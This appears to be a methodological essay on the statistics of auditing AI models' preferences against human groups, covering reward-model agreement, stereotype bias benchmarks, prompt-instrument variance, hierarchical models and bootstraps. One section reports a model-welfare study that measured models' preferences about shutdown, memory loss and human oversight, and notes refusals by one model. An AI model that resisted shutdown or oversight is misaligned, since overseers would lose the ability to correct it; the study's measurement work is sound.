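We can conclude very little from the low value for citizenship. With only two groups, any two models either agree or disagree completely. The reported value of 0.0476 is 1/21, so 11 pairs of models agreed and 10 disagreed, which happens when five models favour one group and two favour the other. Seven coin tosses split at least that unevenly 45 per cent of the time. The value for gender corresponds to a split of six models to one, and coin tosses would be at least that uneven one time in eight. The values for income, party and age are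 much harder to attribute to chance.

Agreement was weaker on PRISM, where correlations within attributes ranged from 0.08 to 0.66. Elle's appendix gives the Friedman statistic for PRISM as 295.73, the same as for OpinionQA. Two different datasets are very unlikely to produce the same value, so this is probably a copying error.

### How models can agree without sharing a preference

With this p-value, we can reject the hypothesis that the seven models ordered the groups independently and at random. Legendre's *Species Associations*, an ecology paper that uses W to find species that occur together, treats the overall test as a test of independence. Rejecting independence does not show what the models have in common, which could be a preference or anything else that affects all seven rankings.

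Groups can get very different average ranks even if the models have independent preferences, although Elle reasons that the ranks would be similar. For example, seven models that gave every answer the same reward would have no preferences, but each would place the most evenly divided groups first. Their rankings would be identical, so W would be 1 and the Friedman statistic would reach its maximum of 413.

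Models with strong but unrelated preferences can also rank the groups alike. Suppose each model gives the first of two options a random share between 0 and 1, drawn anew for every question. Its average distance is 0.25 from the 55/45 group and 0.34 from the 80/20 group. Over 493 questions, seven such models would almost certainly all be closer to the 55/45 group on average. This agreement disappears only if the models put all their probability on one option.

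This uniform-answer artefact could account for the whole correlation between the models' rankings. If each model's ranking correlated at 0.82 with the ranking that equal rewards produce, and the models had nothing else in common, their rankings would correlate with one another at 0.82², or 0.67. Elle's ranking also resembles the artefact. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found unusually even answers among people on low incomes and political moderates, and the reward models matched low earners well and people with extreme views badly. This evidence is only suggestive, because Elle does not report how evenly the groups' answers were spread.

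All seven models also share any errors in the human data. Suppose the survey in the hypothetical audit happened to underestimate the rate of declining among people over 55 by 0.06. Any model whose true gap is zero would then show a gap of 0.06, and seven such models would all appear to lean the same way. Testing a hundred models would make the agreement look stronger without correcting the survey.

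In a simple additive model, a correlation of 0.67 means a common component accounts for two thirds of the variance between groups in the models' scores. The correlation is the same whether that component is a shared preference or a shared error. Sampling error is probably a minor part of the component for large groups but could matter more for small religious ones.

The 60 groups also overlap, since each respondent belongs to one group for each of the 12 attributes. A model that is close to conservatives will tend to be close to Republicans and regular churchgoers, partly because they are the same people. In an extreme case, all 60 groups might lie along a single line, with each model independently and equally likely to favour either end. At least six of the seven models would then favour the same end one time in eight, giving a Friedman statistic of 211 or more. The usual p-value for such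 a result is far below 0.001, because the test treats what is effectively a single comparison as 60 separate ones.

### How many independent models there are

Three of the seven models come from one project, OpenAssistant, and two of those are built on Pythia base models. If these three ranked the groups identically and the other four ranked them at random, the Friedman statistic would average about 110, enough for a p-value below 0.001. But the mean correlation would be only 0.14, so the OpenAssistant models alone cannot explain a value of 0.67. Counting them as one leaves five models, which just meets Lin's minimum for a general claim if the rest are independent. They may not be, because developers of open reward models often use overlapping sets of human choices.

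A reward model's values also depend on its base model. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) reports systematic differences in values between reward models built on Meta's Llama and those built on Google's Gemma. The differences remained when the researchers trained their own reward models and controlled for the source and amount of preference data. Two reward models with the same base are therefore partly repeated measurements of that base.

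If seven related models inherited a preference from a common source, that preference is real and affects the people who use systems trained with them, but it gives little reason to expect the same preference in a model from another source. An error in the survey can instead make the models appear to agree on a gap that none of them has.

### Separating preference from error

An auditor can remove the shared sampling error by splitting the respondents at random into two halves. She ranks the groups for one model using the first half and for another model using the second, then correlates the two rankings. The sampling errors now come from different people, so they cannot create agreement on their own. Small groups would still look too far away in both halves, which she can prevent by drawing the same number of people from every group. Each half is noisier than the full sample, which will lower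 the correlation somewhat. She can roughly estimate this reduction by correlating a single model's rankings across the two halves.

Splitting the questions into two halves tests whether the ranking of groups recurs on new questions. Keeping all the questions on a topic in the same half is better than splitting up Pew's runs of related questions. If income groups keep their order when one model is tested on questions about guns and another on questions about science, the agreement between the models does not depend on a particular set of questions.

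Neither split removes the uniform-answer artefact, which recurs with new respondents and new questions. For that, the auditor needs the uniform-answer baseline, which for a reward model means giving every answer the same reward. She can rank the groups by their distance from this baseline and calculate a partial correlation, which estimates how far two models agree beyond what their similarity to the baseline would produce:

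(r₁₂ − r₁b × r₂b) / √[(1 − r₁b²)(1 − r₂b²)]

Here r₁₂ is the correlation between the two models' rankings, and r₁b and r₂b are their correlations with the baseline's. If the two models correlated at 0.67 with each other and at 0.70 with the baseline, the partial correlation would be 0.35, so controlling for the baseline would remove about half of the apparent agreement. She should also multiply the rewards by several constants, because a ranking of groups that holds only on one arbitrary scale is weak evidence of a preference.

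Elle reports none of these checks. The main analysis uses a single prompt format, which lists the options in their original order. In a separate check, Elle varied the order, numbering and labels on one question about automation and found no significant change in how the models ranked its four answers. One question is too few to show that the ranking of 60 groups is stable. The study therefore shows that the seven models' scores rank the groups alike, but not that the models share a preference for some groups' opinions over others'.

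### Bias in 27 reward models

Elle also tested the reward models on StereoSet, which avoids some of these problems because it doesn't require a survey of each group. StereoSet pairs each short context with a stereotypical continuation, one that contradicts the stereotype, and one that is unrelated. UltraRM and LLM-Blender preferred the stereotypical continuations, while several other models had no clear preference.

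Ghazaryan and Dönmez used StereoSet on a larger scale, with 16 dedicated reward models and 11 language models scored similarly. They counted how often each model gave the higher reward to the stereotypical continuation of a pair. This count does not change if all rewards are multiplied by a constant, and it requires no estimate of any group's opinions. UltraRM, which is in both studies, gave the stereotype the higher reward in about 68 per cent of pairs, so two teams have now found the same lean in it on the same dataset.

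Averages often hid larger biases. Skywork-8B, one of five models that the researchers examined in detail, looked almost neutral overall, choosing the stereotype in 51 per cent of all pairs. It did so in 64 per cent of pairs about gender and 58 per cent about profession, but only 43 per cent about race and 40 per cent about religion, so the opposite biases nearly cancelled out. The result for religion is the least certain, as it rests on 78 pairs. An auditor should therefore report the gap by topic as well as on average.

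The models agreed on only some stereotypes. Of the 16 dedicated reward models, 12 significantly preferred gender stereotypes and none significantly preferred the reverse. On race, seven leaned towards the stereotypes and seven leaned against them. A different test, WinoGender, compares sentences about occupations that are identical except for their pronouns. Six models leaned towards male pronouns, four towards female ones, and six showed no clear lean.

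Some models looked unbiased on one test and biased on the other. ArmoRM-8B was almost perfectly balanced on WinoGender, but it had the strongest preference for gender stereotypes on StereoSet of the five models examined in detail. These results are compatible, because a model that prefers "he" for surgeons and "she" for nurses could be balanced over all occupations and still favour stereotypes. The two tests measure different gaps, so evidence that one gap persists is not evidence about the other.

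Using more models does not solve the problem of independence either. Ghazaryan and Dönmez caution that their five main models are not independent samples, because three have Llama-3 or Llama-3.1 bases and the developers of INF-ORM-70B derived its training data from Skywork's. Shared data evidently does not guarantee similar preferences, since INF-ORM-70B and Skywork-8B had similar profiles on StereoSet but differed on WinoGender, where Skywork-8B chose the male version in 73 per cent of pairs and INF-ORM-70B in only 53 per cent.

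Base models had a clearer influence on one of the study's main correlations. Across 24 models, those with higher scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, were also more likely to avoid racial stereotypes (rank correlation 0.56). The association disappeared when the researchers compared models only within the same base-model family, so the effective sample size for this question was closer to the small number of families than to 24.

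Prompt wording could also reverse a model's apparent preference. InternLM2-7B chose the stereotype in 41 per cent of StereoSet pairs when the prompt contained only the context sentence, and in 55 per cent when the researchers added an instruction to continue the text.

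## The same preferences measured in five ways: prompts as a random sample

Psychologists faced the problem of unrepresentative prompts long before language models existed, in experiments with lists of words. *Can We Count on LLMs?* (Ball, Chen and Herley, 2024) retells a thought experiment that Coleman proposed in 1964. Two researchers disagree about whether people are better at some task, such as typing, with nouns or with verbs. There is actually no difference on average across all English nouns and verbs. Each researcher draws some nouns and verbs at random and tests people on them. One finds that people do significantly better with nouns, and the other finds that they do significantly better with verbs. Both would probably get their result again if they tested new people on the same words, but neither result holds for nouns and verbs in general.

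Suppose typing times vary between words with a standard deviation of 50 milliseconds, and each researcher picks 20 nouns and 20 verbs at random. Even if nouns and verbs take equally long to type on average, the difference between the two lists' average times has a standard deviation of 50 × √(2/20), or about 16 milliseconds. If each researcher tests enough people to reduce the standard error from people to 4 milliseconds, any difference above about 8 will look significant. About 63 per cent of researchers would then report a significant difference, half in favour of nouns and half in favour of verbs. Testing more people would raise that percentage, because it would reduce the standard error without reducing the variation from the choice of words.

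Clark took up the example in 1973 and called the mistake the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy. A factor is a fixed effect if its tested levels are the only ones of interest, and a random effect if they represent a larger population. The two researchers make claims about all nouns and verbs, so words are a random effect, but they treat words as fixed in their significance tests. Whether a prompt is fixed or random also depends on the claim. An auditor can treat a template as fixed when auditing a product that always uses it, but not when auditing how the model treats a group of principals in general.

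Ball and colleagues applied the argument to language models by asking GPT-4 to count how often a word appeared in a list. For lists of 20 words, GPT-4 was right in 48.2 per cent of 500 trials with a wording that put the question before the list, and 76.2 per cent with one that put it after. The usual 95 per cent margin for 500 trials is about 4 percentage points, far less than the difference between the wordings. They conclude that this margin is only a lower bound on the real uncertainty. GPT-4 is long out of date, and estimating how much accuracy varies with wording in general requires a larger sample than two prompts.

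### Five instruments, 15 outcomes

In *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, Hung (2026) sampled entire prompt formats for eliciting preferences, here called instruments. The study belongs to research on model welfare, the question of whether AI systems have interests that deserve moral consideration. Earlier studies in this field had reported conflicting findings about what models prefer, but they had used different models, outcomes and instruments. Hung kept the models and outcomes the same and changed only the instrument.

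| Instrument | What the model has to do | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | Choose between two described outcomes | A utility fitted to its choices over many pairs |
| Numerical ramp | Collect points when one option also carries a cost, given as a number | The level at which it stops taking the points |
| Verbal ramp | The same, with the cost described in words | The same |
| Exchange rate | State how much of one outcome is worth a given amount of another | The logarithm of the rate |
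| Self-prediction | Predict which of two outcomes it will choose | A utility fitted to its predictions |

The 15 outcomes included shutdown, loss of memory between conversations, human oversight and repetitive work. Hung asked eight models about each one using all five instruments and repeated everything five times, collecting 11,400 answers.

These are the models' own preferences, with no human group for comparison, but the results also apply to gaps. An auditor calculates a gap by subtracting the group's average answer from the model's. If the group's answer stays the same, any effect of the instrument on the model's answer changes the gap by the same amount. The effect would cancel only if people reacted to the instrument in the same way as the model, and Tjuatja and colleagues found that models often don't react to changes in survey questions as people do.

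### Splitting the variance

Hung analysed the scores with generalisability theory, which Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972 for psychological tests. The theory treats a measurement as one draw from all the measurements a researcher could have made, and estimates how much of the variance comes from each source. The method needs a score for every combination of model, instrument, outcome and repetition. Three models had too many missing scores, so the analysis covered only GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

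| Component | Variance | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 0.1883 | Differences between outcomes that all models and instruments share |
| Model by outcome | 0.0279 | A model's departures from the other models that recur with every instrument |
| Instrument by outcome | 0.3124 | Changes that an instrument causes in all models alike |
| Model by instrument by outcome | 0.1963 | A model's departures from the others that appear only with a particular instrument |
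| Residual | 0.3279 | Variation between repetitions |

Hung's main result compares the two components that distinguish one model from another:

0.1963 / (0.1963 + 0.0279) = 0.876

So 87.6 per cent of the variance that distinguishes the models' preferences depends on the instrument, and 12.4 per cent recurs across instruments.

The share would not be zero even if instruments had no effect, because some are less precise than others and all the components are estimates. Hung simulated 200 studies of the same size in which each model answered all five instruments from a single set of preferences. The average share was 27.8 per cent, the 95th percentile was 36.5 per cent, and no study came close to 87.6 per cent.

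The generalisability coefficient gives the reliability of the models' profiles, meaning their scores across the 15 outcomes. It is the correlation to expect between the differences that one set of instruments finds among models and those that a new set of the same size would find. For i instruments and r repetitions,

G = V(model by outcome) / [V(model by outcome) + V(three-way)/i + V(residual)/(i × r)]

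With five of each, this is 0.0279 / (0.0279 + 0.0393 + 0.0131), or 0.348.

With one instrument and one repetition, G is 0.0279 / (0.0279 + 0.1963 + 0.3279), or 0.051. Hung applies this figure to the published studies with a single instrument and concludes that such a study reproduces about a twentieth of the variance in the profile it reports. The figure is too low for studies that repeat their prompts, because five repetitions raise G to 0.096 and infinitely many would raise it to 0.124. If the scores follow a normal distribution, two instruments with a correlation of 0.096 agree 53 per cent of the time on whether a model accepts an outcome more or less readily than other models do, compared with 50 per cent by chance.

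Researchers often require a coefficient of 0.80 before they use a measurement to make decisions about individual cases. Solving the formula for the number of instruments, with five repetitions, gives

i = [0.80/0.20] × (0.1963 + 0.3279/5) / 0.0279 = 37.5

which means 38 instruments. Doubling the repetitions in the actual study would raise the coefficient only from 0.348 to 0.378, while doubling the instruments would raise it to 0.516. In the audit of people over 55, too, a tenfold increase in answers per wording hardly improved the precision.

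The figure of 38 instruments is very uncertain. Hung gives no confidence intervals, but rough ones can be calculated from the variance components if the effects are independent and normally distributed. The 95 per cent interval is about 0.04 to 0.58 for the coefficient of 0.348, and 15 to more than 500 for the number of instruments needed to reach 0.80. These intervals are wide because the model-by-outcome component is small and estimated from only five models. The instrument share is better established, with an interval of roughly 73 to 99 per cent. It stayed between 77.7 and 93.4 per cent when any one instrument or model was left out, and when four outcomes that the verbal ramp could not grade by intensity were left out.

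Some outcomes had much higher coefficients than the average. When Hung analysed each outcome separately, human oversight had a coefficient of 0.894, criticism 0.769 and the properties of a successor model 0.746. Four others, including weight deletion and memory, had a coefficient of zero. With five models and five instruments, an outcome on which the models do not differ has about a 5 per cent chance of reaching 0.67, so one or two of 15 outcomes could do so by luck. Luck is unlikely to explain a coefficient as high as the one for human oversight.

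### What an audit of one model needs

The 87.6 per cent describes differences between models. An auditor who compares one model with one group has to count the components differently. Preferences that all models share count towards the stable part of this model's profile, which is then 0.1883 + 0.0279 = 0.2162. Distortions that an instrument causes in all models count towards the part that changes with the instrument, which is then 0.3124 + 0.1963 = 0.5087. The instrument's share falls to 70 per cent, and the coefficient for five instruments with five repetitions rises to 0.65. Changing the instrument still matters a great deal, but about 11 instruments would be enough for a coefficient of 0.80, rather than 38.

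Neither calculation applies to an average gap. The five instruments produce scores in different units, so Hung rescaled them to give every model the same mean and spread with every instrument. This removes any general tendency of a model to accept or reject outcomes. The gap of 0.06 in the hypothetical audit is such a tendency, so the same rescaling would have removed it. An auditor who wants to know whether her average gap persists across instruments needs instruments that share a scale, such as the percentage of requests the model declines.

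### How far to trust the study

Hung, an independent researcher, carried out the study for a research sprint in August 2026 and made all the calls to the models within only 102 minutes. The missing scores are a larger concern, because whether a score was missing depended on how the model responded to the instruments. Claude Opus 4.8 refused 18 per cent of the scored prompts and answered exactly zero to every scored exchange-rate question. Hermes, a variant of Llama, often ran past the length limit. The results therefore describe only models that give usable answers on all five instruments.

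Rescaling can also magnify noise. Gemini stayed in the analysis although 96 per cent of its exchange-rate answers were zero. Giving these scores the same spread as the others inflates the few nonzero ones. This cannot explain the main result, since the instrument share remained above 81 per cent whichever instrument Hung removed.

A harder problem is that the instruments may measure different things. When Hung averaged each instrument's results over the models, forced choice and self-prediction correlated at 0.99 and the two ramps at 0.86, but forced choice correlated at only 0.01 with the numerical ramp and −0.29 with the verbal one. The five instruments are therefore closer to three independent ones. In a forced choice, a model picks which of two outcomes it would rather have, while a ramp measures how bad an outcome has to get before the model gives up points to avoid it. People's answers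 to two such questions could also differ without either being wrong. If the instruments do measure different things, the average over 38 instruments would be a precise measure of a mixture. The negative correlation could also come from a mistake in the direction of the verbal ramp's favourable version, which Hung had to write.

The projection to 38 also assumes that the five instruments and any future ones come from one population, so that future instruments will resemble these five, near-duplicates included. The instruments were not drawn that way, and neither are most samples of prompts. The study tests whether preferences persist across new instruments and repeated answers, but it does not test new wordings or new questions because it used one wording per instrument and a fixed list of outcomes.

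### A hierarchical model for a group gap

The same approach works for a gap with a human group. Let y be one answer from source s, which is either the AI system or a group of principals, to question q in wording w. A hierarchical model describes it as a sum:

y = μ(s) + a(q) + b(s,q) + c(s,q,w) + e

- μ(s) is the source's average answer over all questions. For a group, this is the group average.
- a(q) is the question effect. Nearly everyone declines some requests, and hardly anyone declines others.
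- b(s,q) is the source's own deviation on that question. For a group, it is the group-by-question deviation.
- c(s,q,w) is the wording effect.
- e is the residual, which includes output sampling for a model and differences between members for a group.

The average gap Δ is μ(model) − μ(group). The gap on a single question is Δ + b(model,q) − b(group,q), because the question effect is the same for the model and the group and cancels. In the audit, the difference between the two b terms has a standard deviation of 0.15 across questions.

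The model is hierarchical because it estimates the individual effects together with the distributions they come from. It treats a, b, c and e as draws from normal distributions with means of zero and estimates the standard deviation of each, so the 100 questions in the audit also provide information about questions the auditor never asked. A hierarchical model also pulls uncertain estimates towards the average, which matters most for small groups.

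Statisticians call a(q) a random intercept because it moves the level of each question up or down for everyone. The b terms amount to a random slope, which lets the difference between the model and the group vary from question to question. A statistical model with random intercepts but no random slopes holds the true gap constant across questions, so it does not account for how the choice of questions affects the gap, though it may appear to.

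That assumption makes the standard error too small. If the auditor subtracts the group's answers from the model's and leaves out the b terms, the statistical model has to attribute the variation between questions to the wordings. It then divides that variation by 500 instead of 100:

Standard error = √[(0.10² + 0.15²)/500 + 0.40²/10,000] = 0.009

The correct value is 0.016. If the true average gap were zero, she would report a significant gap about 27 per cent of the time instead of 5. As with pseudoreplication, adding more wordings per question would raise this false-positive rate.

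Interactions like b can be larger than the averages people usually report. *DEPART* (Uppadhyay, Kodali and colleagues, 2026) fitted a hierarchical model to the accuracy of seven language models in more than 60 languages. On reasoning tasks, the interaction between model and benchmark accounted for 46.3 per cent of the variance, more than the overall differences between the models. An additive model has only one effect for each language, benchmark and model, so it cannot detect such interactions. The study measured accuracy, so it does not estimate how much preferences vary in this way.

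### The chance that a gap keeps its sign

The audit's average gap is 3.7 standard errors from zero, but it keeps its sign on only about 66 per cent of new questions. That percentage comes from dividing the average gap by σ, the standard deviation of the gap across questions:

P(same sign) = Φ(Δ/σ) = Φ(0.06/0.15) = Φ(0.4) = 0.66

Here Φ is the share of a standard normal distribution below a given value. Because the formula uses σ instead of the standard error, adding questions does not raise the result. With 1,000 questions, the same gap would be almost 12 standard errors from zero but would keep its sign only 66 per cent of the time.

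The probability ranges from 57 to 73 per cent over the confidence interval for Δ, which runs from 0.028 to 0.092. At the estimated Δ, it falls to 63 per cent if the new question is asked in only one wording, because the standard deviation rises to √(0.15² + 0.10²), or 0.18.

The formula assumes that the gaps follow a normal distribution. If the model refuses far too often on ten questions about medication and agrees with people over 55 on the rest, the average could be positive while most gaps are close to zero. A plot of the gaps for all 100 questions would show this. Counting the positive gaps is less reliable, because measurement noise can push small gaps across zero. The hierarchical model separates that noise from the real variation. The probability of the same sign is more useful than the p-value to a principal who wants to know what the system will do with her next request.

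### Fitting the model with HiBayES

*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) describes software that researchers at the UK AI Security Institute have published for fitting hierarchical models to AI test results. Most test answers are right or wrong, so the software works with the logit of the success rate, log[p/(1 − p)], because adding effects on this scale keeps the probability between 0 and 1. In one example, each AI model has an average ability, its ability in a domain such as coding varies around that average, and its ability on a single benchmark varies around its ability in the domain. An auditor would also need terms for questions and wordings, and would record whether a model declines or complies instead of whether it answers correctly.

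The Bayesian method starts with a prior distribution for every unknown quantity, which expresses what values the analyst considers plausible, and combines these priors with the data to get a posterior distribution. The posteriors of such models rarely have a simple formula, so the software draws thousands of random samples from them. It runs four chains of draws and discards the first 2,000 draws in each as a warm-up. The analyst then checks that the chains have converged to the same distribution, for example with the Gelman–Rubin statistic, which compares the variation between chains with the variation within them and should be close to 1.

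The auditor can also use the draws to calculate the probability that the gap is positive on a new question. Each draw contains a value for the average gap, Δ, and one for the gap's standard deviation across questions, σ. The auditor calculates Φ(Δ/σ) in every draw and averages the results, which accounts for the uncertainty about both Δ and σ.

In their first example, Luettgau and colleagues tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions. They estimated its success rate at 47 per cent in coding (95 per cent interval 44 to 49) and 84 per cent in reasoning (83 to 85). Pooling the answers would give about 78 per cent overall, mainly because there are more reasoning questions. The hierarchical model's overall estimate is midway between the two domains' rates, with an interval wide enough to cover both. The wide interval is realistic because two domains are a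 very small sample of everything a language model can do.

The intervals for single domains are wider than the conventional error bars mainly because they are 95 per cent intervals, while the bars show one standard error and so are roughly 68 per cent intervals. The paper also presents this extra width as caution, but an ordinary 95 per cent interval for coding runs from 44 to 50 per cent, almost the same as the Bayesian one. With this much data, the hierarchical model mainly improves the overall estimate.

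By default, Luettgau and colleagues treat two models as equivalent if the interval for one lies entirely inside the interval for the other. This would cause trouble in an audit, because with little data a wide interval can easily contain a narrower one even if the models differ a lot. To show that there is no meaningful gap, an auditor should check that the whole interval for the gap lies within a range she considers negligible, for example −0.02 to 0.02.

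The other default is the prior for how much domains and benchmarks differ, a half-normal distribution with a scale of 0.1 on the logit scale. Near a rate of 80 per cent, the audit's standard deviation of 0.15 corresponds to about 0.9 on the logit scale. If the same prior were used for the variation between questions, even 100 precisely measured questions would leave the estimated standard deviation about a fifth too low, and the gap would seem more consistent than it is. A prior with a scale of 0.5, which the paper uses for individual tasks in another example, would barely lower the estimate.

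### GSM-Symbolic, analysed again

A dispute over a mathematics test shows how much the choice of statistical model can change the conclusions. In 2025, Mirzadeh and colleagues published GSM-Symbolic, a test based on 100 school-level problems, with 50 variants of each that used different names and numbers. They reported that 25 language models consistently did worse on the variants than on the originals, and took this as evidence that the models could not really reason. Comparing originals with variants has the same structure as comparing a model with a group, because each problem has its own level of difficulty and the difference between the two versions may vary across problems.

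In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) reran 20 of the models, all open-weight with at most 27 billion parameters. For each, they fitted a hierarchical model with a fixed effect for variants and a random intercept for each problem. The change in accuracy was significant for 8 of the 20 models. After a correction for testing 20 models, it remained significant only for phi-2, whose accuracy fell from 60 to 40 per cent.

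These results weaken the original claim about single models, but they don't show that the other models were unaffected. Accuracy fell in 19 of the 20 models, and the average drop over all 20 was 5.3 percentage points. The confidence intervals are wide because each model answered only 100 original problems, which limits the precision however many variants there are. For gemma-2-9b-it, the interval for the odds of a correct answer on the variants runs from 0.18 to 1.31 times the odds on the originals. A joint hierarchical model of all 20 would have been a better test for a common decline. The 19 declines are not independent, because every model answered the same 100 originals, which may have been easier than their variants.

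There is some evidence that they were easier. Długosz and colleagues found that the variants contained larger numbers, which makes the arithmetic harder. When they controlled for number size, the decline remained significant in only four of the eight language models. A decline that loses significance has not necessarily disappeared, though. In gemma-2b, the odds ratio moved only from 0.42 to 0.49, while the p-value rose from 0.030 to 0.081. An audit of preferences can be confounded in the same way if a paraphrase makes a request sound more dangerous, because the gap then reflects a change in content.

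The disagreement with Mirzadeh and colleagues comes partly from the statistics and partly from the new runs, which produced different answers, possibly because developers had updated the models. For gemma-7b, the original study reported a decline of 24 points, while the new one found a decline of 0.3 points.

The statistical model has a random intercept for each problem but no random slope, so it assumes that variants make every problem harder by the same amount. Długosz and colleagues first took their p-values from a single fit of this model, but later switched to a bootstrap. They resampled the problems 2,000 times, keeping each problem with all its variants, and refitted the model each time. If the decline varies between problems, the estimates vary between resamples, even though the model has no term for that variation. The two methods disagreed about significance in 14 of 132 estimates.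 In 11 of those, only the single fit gave a significant result. A missing random slope would produce this pattern, but the single fit had also failed to converge in five of the 11.

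## Fifty wordings of one request: bootstrapping over paraphrases

Resampling whole problems, as Długosz and colleagues did, accounts for differences between problems, but an auditor needs many wordings of the same request to learn whether a gap would recur under new ones. Blumer, Kumar and colleagues used 50 in *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (2026). They asked language models to choose between two numbers, two baby names or two fictional cities. Neither option was correct, yet the choices followed patterns, including a slight preference for names with soft sounds, like the nonsense word "bouba", over names with sharp ones, like "kiki".

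### One request in 50 forms

The researchers started from the question "Which of these two names do you prefer?" and had a language model paraphrase it in five rounds of ten, showing it the earlier versions each time so that it would not repeat them. They collected about 200 items of each kind, arranged them in a circle in random order, and paired every item with its two neighbours. Each model chose one item from every pair, in both orders and under all 50 wordings, for a total of about 200 × 2 × 50 = 20,000 choices per model and kind of item. The models were Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 Mini and, except for cities, Qwen 3.5 35B.

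Averaged over the wordings, all five models shared some strong preferences. Each chose the higher number in 70 to 79 per cent of comparisons, and the name more common among babies born in 2020 in 65 to 75 per cent. A few preferences also held under nearly every individual wording. Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured cities with names from antiquity or mythology, such as Babylon and Atlantis, under essentially all 50 wordings, and avoided cities named after medieval trades or chess just as consistently.

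The preference for whichever option came first was less stable. Commands such as "please indicate" seemed to favour the first option, while questions with an inserted clause may have favoured the second, at least for names and cities. Blumer and colleagues also split the variance of the win rates into parts for wordings, pairs and noise. They do not say which preference these figures describe, but the figures are consistent with how often models chose the first option, averaged over both orders of a pair. If so, and if wording effects are normally distributed, one can estimate how many wordings would reverse a model's average preference.

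| Model | Items | Average choice of the first option | Standard deviation across wordings | Wordings expected to reverse the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Names | 82% | 0.06 | under 1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Numbers | 63% | 0.10 | 10% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Cities | 51% | 0.10 | 46% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Numbers | 59% | 0.08 | 12% |
| GPT-5 Mini | Cities | 39% | 0.06 | 4% |

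Averaged over wordings, the order of the cities appears not to affect Claude Haiku's choices, but only because wordings that favour the first option cancel those that favour the second. With about two in three wordings, its choices would be at least five percentage points away from an even split.

Prompt effects also carried over between datasets. A wording that favoured first-listed names tended to favour first-listed cities too, and the researchers found similar correlations in three of the models. This matters for any audit that reuses its wordings, because part of the effect evidently comes from the wording itself and recurs on every question.

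### What the p-values cover

For each preference, Blumer and colleagues averaged a pair's results over both orders and all 50 wordings, then ran a t-test on the pair averages. They corrected the p-values for 183 tests. Using 200 pairs as the sample, instead of 20,000 choices, avoids pseudoreplication, and the researchers call their p-values conservative. However, the test treats the 50 wordings as fixed, so the p-values apply to new pairs but not to new wordings.

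GPT-5 Mini's choices between numbers show how much this can matter. It chose the first number 48 per cent of the time, a small deviation from 50 that is nevertheless significant at the 0.001 level after the correction. On the reading of the variance figures above, the standard error with fixed wordings is

√(0.002/200 + 0.043/10,000) = 0.004

where 0.002 is the variance between pairs and 0.043 the noise. The variance between wordings is 0.004, and treating the 50 wordings as a sample adds a third term:

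√(0.002/200 + 0.043/10,000 + 0.004/50) = 0.010

The deviation shrinks from about 5 standard errors to 2. Its p-value is then about 0.04 before correcting for multiple comparisons, and it is far from significant afterward.

The evidence for a preference for higher numbers is much stronger. GPT-5 Mini chose the higher number 76 per cent of the time, and even a standard deviation of 0.10 across wordings would contribute only 0.10/√50, or 0.014, to the standard error. The choice of items is unlikely to explain the preference either. Blumer and colleagues tested what chance alone can produce by ranking the items at random and using that ranking to settle every comparison. In three such rankings, the higher number won 41, 48 and 55 per cent of the time.

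The researchers separately tested whether win rates varied between wordings by more than noise would explain. They report p < 0.001 for nearly all models and datasets, but their table shows this for 9 of the 14 combinations, with another 3 below 0.05. Each model answered each prompt only once, so the noise term combines variation from output sampling with any effect a wording has on a particular pair. The study therefore tests whether preferences persist across wordings and pairs, but not across repeated answers.

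### Resampling questions, then wordings

A bootstrap uses the data as a stand-in for the population they came from. The auditor draws many new datasets from her own and sees how much the result changes from one to the next. In the audit of people over 55, each of the 100 questions has its own five wordings, and the procedure is as follows.

1. Draw 100 questions at random from the 100, with replacement, so that some appear several times and others not at all.
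2. For each question drawn, draw five of its five wordings with replacement, and keep all 20 answers to each.
3. Recalculate the gap for every group on the drawn data.
4. Repeat this 10,000 times. The range that holds the middle 95 per cent of a group's gaps is its interval.

The result depends heavily on what the auditor resamples.

| Unit resampled | Standard error in the audit |
|---|---|
| Single answers | 0.004 |
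| Single wordings, with their answers | 0.009 |
| Whole questions, with their wordings and answers | 0.016 |
| Questions, then wordings within them | 0.017 |

Resampling single answers repeats the pseudoreplication mistake. *In-Context Learning for Pure Exploration* (2025), a machine-learning paper with similarly nested data, and *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026), on testing AI agents that operate computers, both warn that this kind of resampling understates uncertainty.

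The last two rows of the table differ slightly because each question's average already contains some wording noise, and resampling the wordings counts it twice. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) describes the hierarchical bootstrap, which also resamples within clusters, as more conservative than the cluster bootstrap, which keeps each sampled cluster intact. With 100 questions, the auditor can use either. If her claim concerns only the 100 questions on her list, she should resample only the wordings, which gives a standard error of about 0.005.

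For a simple average gap, the bootstrap gives roughly the same answer as the variance formula. It is more useful for results without a convenient formula, such as a group's rank or the probability that a given group is the closest to the model. But it does not correct a biased measure, so an unsigned distance that noise has pushed upwards stays too high in the resamples.

### Templates shared by every question

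Blumer and colleagues used the same 50 wordings for every pair, as most survey-based audits do with their templates. The bootstrap must therefore draw templates once per resample and apply that draw to all questions. If it drew them separately for each question, the shared effects would falsely appear to cancel.

Suppose the audit used five templates for all its questions, and each template shifted the model's rate of declining on every question by an amount with a standard deviation of 0.05. This adds a term to the variance from the first section:

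0.000261 + 0.05²/5 = 0.000761

The standard error rises from 0.016 to about 0.028. Asking more questions reduces only the first part, so the standard error can never fall below 0.022.

Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues describe an extreme case of a shared effect in *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026). They studied the Political Compass Test, which uses 62 statements to place people on an economic and a social axis, each running from −10 to 10. If every statement lists "strongly disagree" first, a model that always picks the first option scores 4.36 points towards the authoritarian end of the social axis. Averaging over reversed orders brings the score back to zero.

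With only five templates, the bootstrap becomes unreliable. If order is ignored, there are just 126 ways to draw five templates from five with replacement, so the resamples cover few possibilities. They also vary too little, because their spread is measured around the average of those five templates instead of the true average. With k templates, the bootstrap estimate of the variance they contribute is on average (k − 1)/k of the true value, which for five templates is a fifth too low.

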